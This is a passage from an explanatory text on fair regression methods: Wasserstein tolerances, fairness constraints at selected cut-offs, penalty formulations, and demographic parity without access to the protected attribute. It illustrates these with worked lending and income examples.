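They also use their measure to derive an upper limit on differences in pass rates, but it is too loose to be useful here. For the original scores of P and Q, the limit is 2.4, even though the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can never exceed 1. After the designer removes nine tenths of every gap, the limit is still 0.76, although the actual distance is about 0.035.

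### A tolerance in points

A relative tolerance lets a very unequal model stay more unequal than a fairly equal one. Wang, Zhang and Wong, in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, instead set an absolute limit ε on the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups. For two groups and squared error, the best adjustment keeps the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank and changes only the gap. How it changes the gap depends on the distance:

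- A limit on W₂ shrinks every gap by the same factor.
- A limit on W₁ subtracts a fixed amount from every gap and removes those smaller than that amount.
- A limit on W∞ caps every gap at ε and leaves smaller ones alone.

The table applies a limit of 5 points to P and Q.

| Share of own group scoring lower | Original gap | Gap with W₁ limit | Gap with W₂ limit | Gap with W∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
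| 2.3% | 20 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 5 |
| 15.9% | 15 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 84.1% | 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 97.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added squared error | – | 6.8 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

A limit of 5 points therefore means something different for each distance. The W₁ limit is the easiest to meet because it leaves most of the large gaps in place. If a lender uses the scores to turn away the weakest applicants, those gaps matter, so W∞ is the safer choice. If the lender wants to pick out the strongest fifth, W₁ removes nearly all of the gap that affects the selection.

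With three or more groups, the designer usually has to find the adjustment numerically. Wang and colleagues simulated three groups that made up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. When they halved the largest distance, the smallest group's scores moved nearly three times as far as the largest group's, because errors in a small group add less to the total error.

### Predicted incomes in California

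Wang and colleagues tested the method on census survey data for 207,019 working adults in California in 2018. Their model predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including education, occupation and hours worked per week. They used race only to define the groups and adjust the scores, not as a feature in the model.

In the comparison of White and non-White adults, the ordinary model explained 58.2% of the variance in new data. The average gap between the groups was 0.187 on a logarithmic scale, so predicted incomes at the same rank differed by about 20%. With a tolerance of zero, the gap fell by more than 90% and the explained variance fell by only 0.78 percentage points. With a tolerance of about half the original gap, half of the gap remained and the model recovered 61% of the lost accuracy.

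The quadratic rule predicts a recovery of about 73% at that tolerance. Part of the shortfall may come from estimating ranks. About a tenth of the total loss appeared at the last step, where the procedure switches from reconstructed ranks to the original predictions, so not all of the lost accuracy results from enforcing fairness.

A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An auditor who compared each group only with White adults would have missed this gap. With a tolerance of zero, the largest gap fell from 0.279 to 0.082, and the explained variance fell by about one percentage point. Some gap remained because the adjustment came from one sample and was tested on another. Each analysis used a single split of the data, so small differences may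 be due to chance.

### Parity only where it matters

Full independence equalises pass rates at every cut-off, including those nobody will use. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues note that pay-reporting rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom use medians and quartiles, and that auditors of US lenders look at approval rates. They let a designer choose a few cut-offs and require parity only there. The designer can set in advance the share of each group that falls below a cut-off, or require only that this share match the share in the whole population. A third version equalises pass rates across a range of scores.

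This can be far cheaper. Suppose an employer will always use a cut-off of 75, which 6.7% of P and 4.8% of Q pass. The cheapest correction lowers the scores of people in P who are just above 75 and raises those of people in Q who are just below it. Since the groups are equally large, it moves people up to the same distance d from the cut-off in each. The pass rates are equal when

(75 + d − 60)/10 = (75 − d − 50)/15,

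which gives d = 1. Members of P who scored between 75 and 76 now fail, and members of Q who scored between 74 and 75 now pass, so 5.5% of each group passes. The squared error rises by about 0.003. At a cut-off of 51, where the groups differ most, d is 5.8 and the added error is 2.0, still far below 31.25.

In both cases the same people pass as under the full rank rule. These corrections change less because they leave everybody else's score alone, so the differences elsewhere remain. After the correction at 75, half of P and a quarter of Q still score above 60. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities or serve as superficial compliance, and they recommend publishing the choice and testing alternatives. The correction also creates a jump at the cut-off. Somebody in P with 75.9 drops below 75, while somebody with 76.1 keeps their score.

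Their algorithm takes the scores of any model, rounds them to a grid of K values, and learns the correction from data on N people, without needing their responses. The average error in the pass rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + K²/N. A finer grid preserves more accuracy but makes parity harder to reach. They suggest setting K to about the cube root of N, which allows only about 20 different scores when N is 8,000.

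### Penalties in place of limits

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) add to the squared error a penalty of λ times a distance between the groups' predictions. With the squared W₂ distance and two equally large groups, the best score keeps a fraction 0.25/(0.25 + λ) of the gap between the groups at every rank. Setting λ to 0.25 halves the gaps, so this penalty leads to the same scores as a W₂ limit or a relative tolerance.

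Total variation, the other distance they study, is the share of people whose scores would have to change for the groups' distributions to coincide. It doesn't depend on how far those scores would move, so bringing two people's scores closer doesn't reduce it unless the scores become equal. The best adjustment pairs members of the two groups and either gives both the same score or leaves both scores unchanged. With λ = 25 and equally large groups, it equalizes the scores of pairs less than 10 points apart.

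Generali Lince and colleagues associate the W₂ penalty with egalitarianism because everyone shares in the adjustment. They associate total variation with sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The second comparison is doubtful because total variation leaves out the pairs with the largest gaps, and a sufficientarian would want to know whether the people in those pairs have enough.

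In the experiments, models with the W₂ penalty gave better combinations of accuracy and parity, even when parity was measured by total variation. This couldn't happen if the distributions were known perfectly, because the other penalty targets total variation directly. The most likely explanation is that the all-or-nothing adjustment is harder to estimate from a finite sample.

### When the model may not use the attribute

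The rank rule and the versions with a tolerance or selected cut-offs all require each person's group when making a prediction. An organisation may not have that information, and the law may forbid using it, as US law does for adjusting employment tests by race or sex.

Without A, a simple model may be unable to satisfy independence and still make useful predictions. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, consider two groups with normally distributed, uncorrelated features whose variances are twice as large in one group. Every weighted sum of the features then varies more in that group, so the only linear score that satisfies independence gives everyone the same prediction. They show that nonlinear scores can do better, but such scores must treat people according to the group they appear to belong to.

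To extend the loan example, suppose the lender knows each applicant's district and whether they read a certain magazine. Within each district, 20% of Group 1 and 80% of Group 2 read it, and reading it is unrelated to repayment.

| Applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ordinary score | Best independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, readers | 16 | 16 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| North, non-readers | 64 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
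| South, readers | 4 | 64 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| South, non-readers | 16 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In each group, 16 people now have a score of 0.7, 68 have 0.45 and 16 have 0.2. Independence holds exactly, and the lender never asked about group membership. The squared error rises by 0.0425, compared with 0.0375 under the rank rule and 0.0625 if everyone gets the same score.

But the lender achieved this by using magazine readership to guess each applicant's group. Four members of Group 2 live in the North and don't read the magazine. They are as likely to repay as the Northern readers, yet their score falls to 0.45 because they resemble members of Group 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, they no longer get loans, even though the correction was meant to help their group. Chzhen and Schreuder consider their own rule unsuitable for real use because it relies on this kind of guessing.

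Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that the guessing is unavoidable if the designer wants the most accurate independent score. For two groups, and under mild conditions, that score depends on only two things: the ordinary prediction, and how strongly a person's features point to one group or the other,

Δ(x) = Pr(A = 1 | x)/p₁ − Pr(A = 2 | x)/p₂.

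People with Δ = 0, such as the Northern readers, keep their ordinary score. Everyone else's score moves by an amount that depends on Δ, so a person can end up below a member of their own group who had a lower ordinary score, which can't happen under the rank rule. The adjustment also has no explicit formula, so a designer has to compute it numerically.

The lender may want to choose the cut-off later. When the model may use A, applying a cut-off to the best independent score also gives the most accurate independent decisions at that cut-off. Divol and Gaucher show that without A, this holds only if the best decisions never accept someone under a strict standard whom they would reject under a more lenient one. They construct examples in which this condition fails. A single score then still satisfies independence at every cut-off, but at some cut-offs a separate rule would be more accurate.

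Predicting each person's group and applying the rank rule as if the prediction were right makes scores independent of the predicted groups but not of the real ones. In the magazine example, the lender would assign Northern non-readers to Group 1 and Southern readers to Group 2, and toss a coin for everybody else. At a cut-off of 0.5, about 22% of the real Group 1 and 10% of the real Group 2 would then pass. Generali Lince and colleagues found the same problem on simulated data, where this method left much of the gap between the real groups in place.

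Their own method uses Δ directly. It estimates the ordinary score and the probability of belonging to each group, matches people whose features suggest one group with people whose features suggest the other, and moves their scores closer together. The designer needs to know A for the sample that trains the adjustment, but not for new applicants. On data about 20,649 law students and 1,994 US communities, the version with the W₂ penalty nearly matched the combinations of accuracy and parity that the rank rule achieves using A. It matched or beat earlier methods that don't use A, and ran up to 28 times faster than one of them. The method so far works only for two groups.
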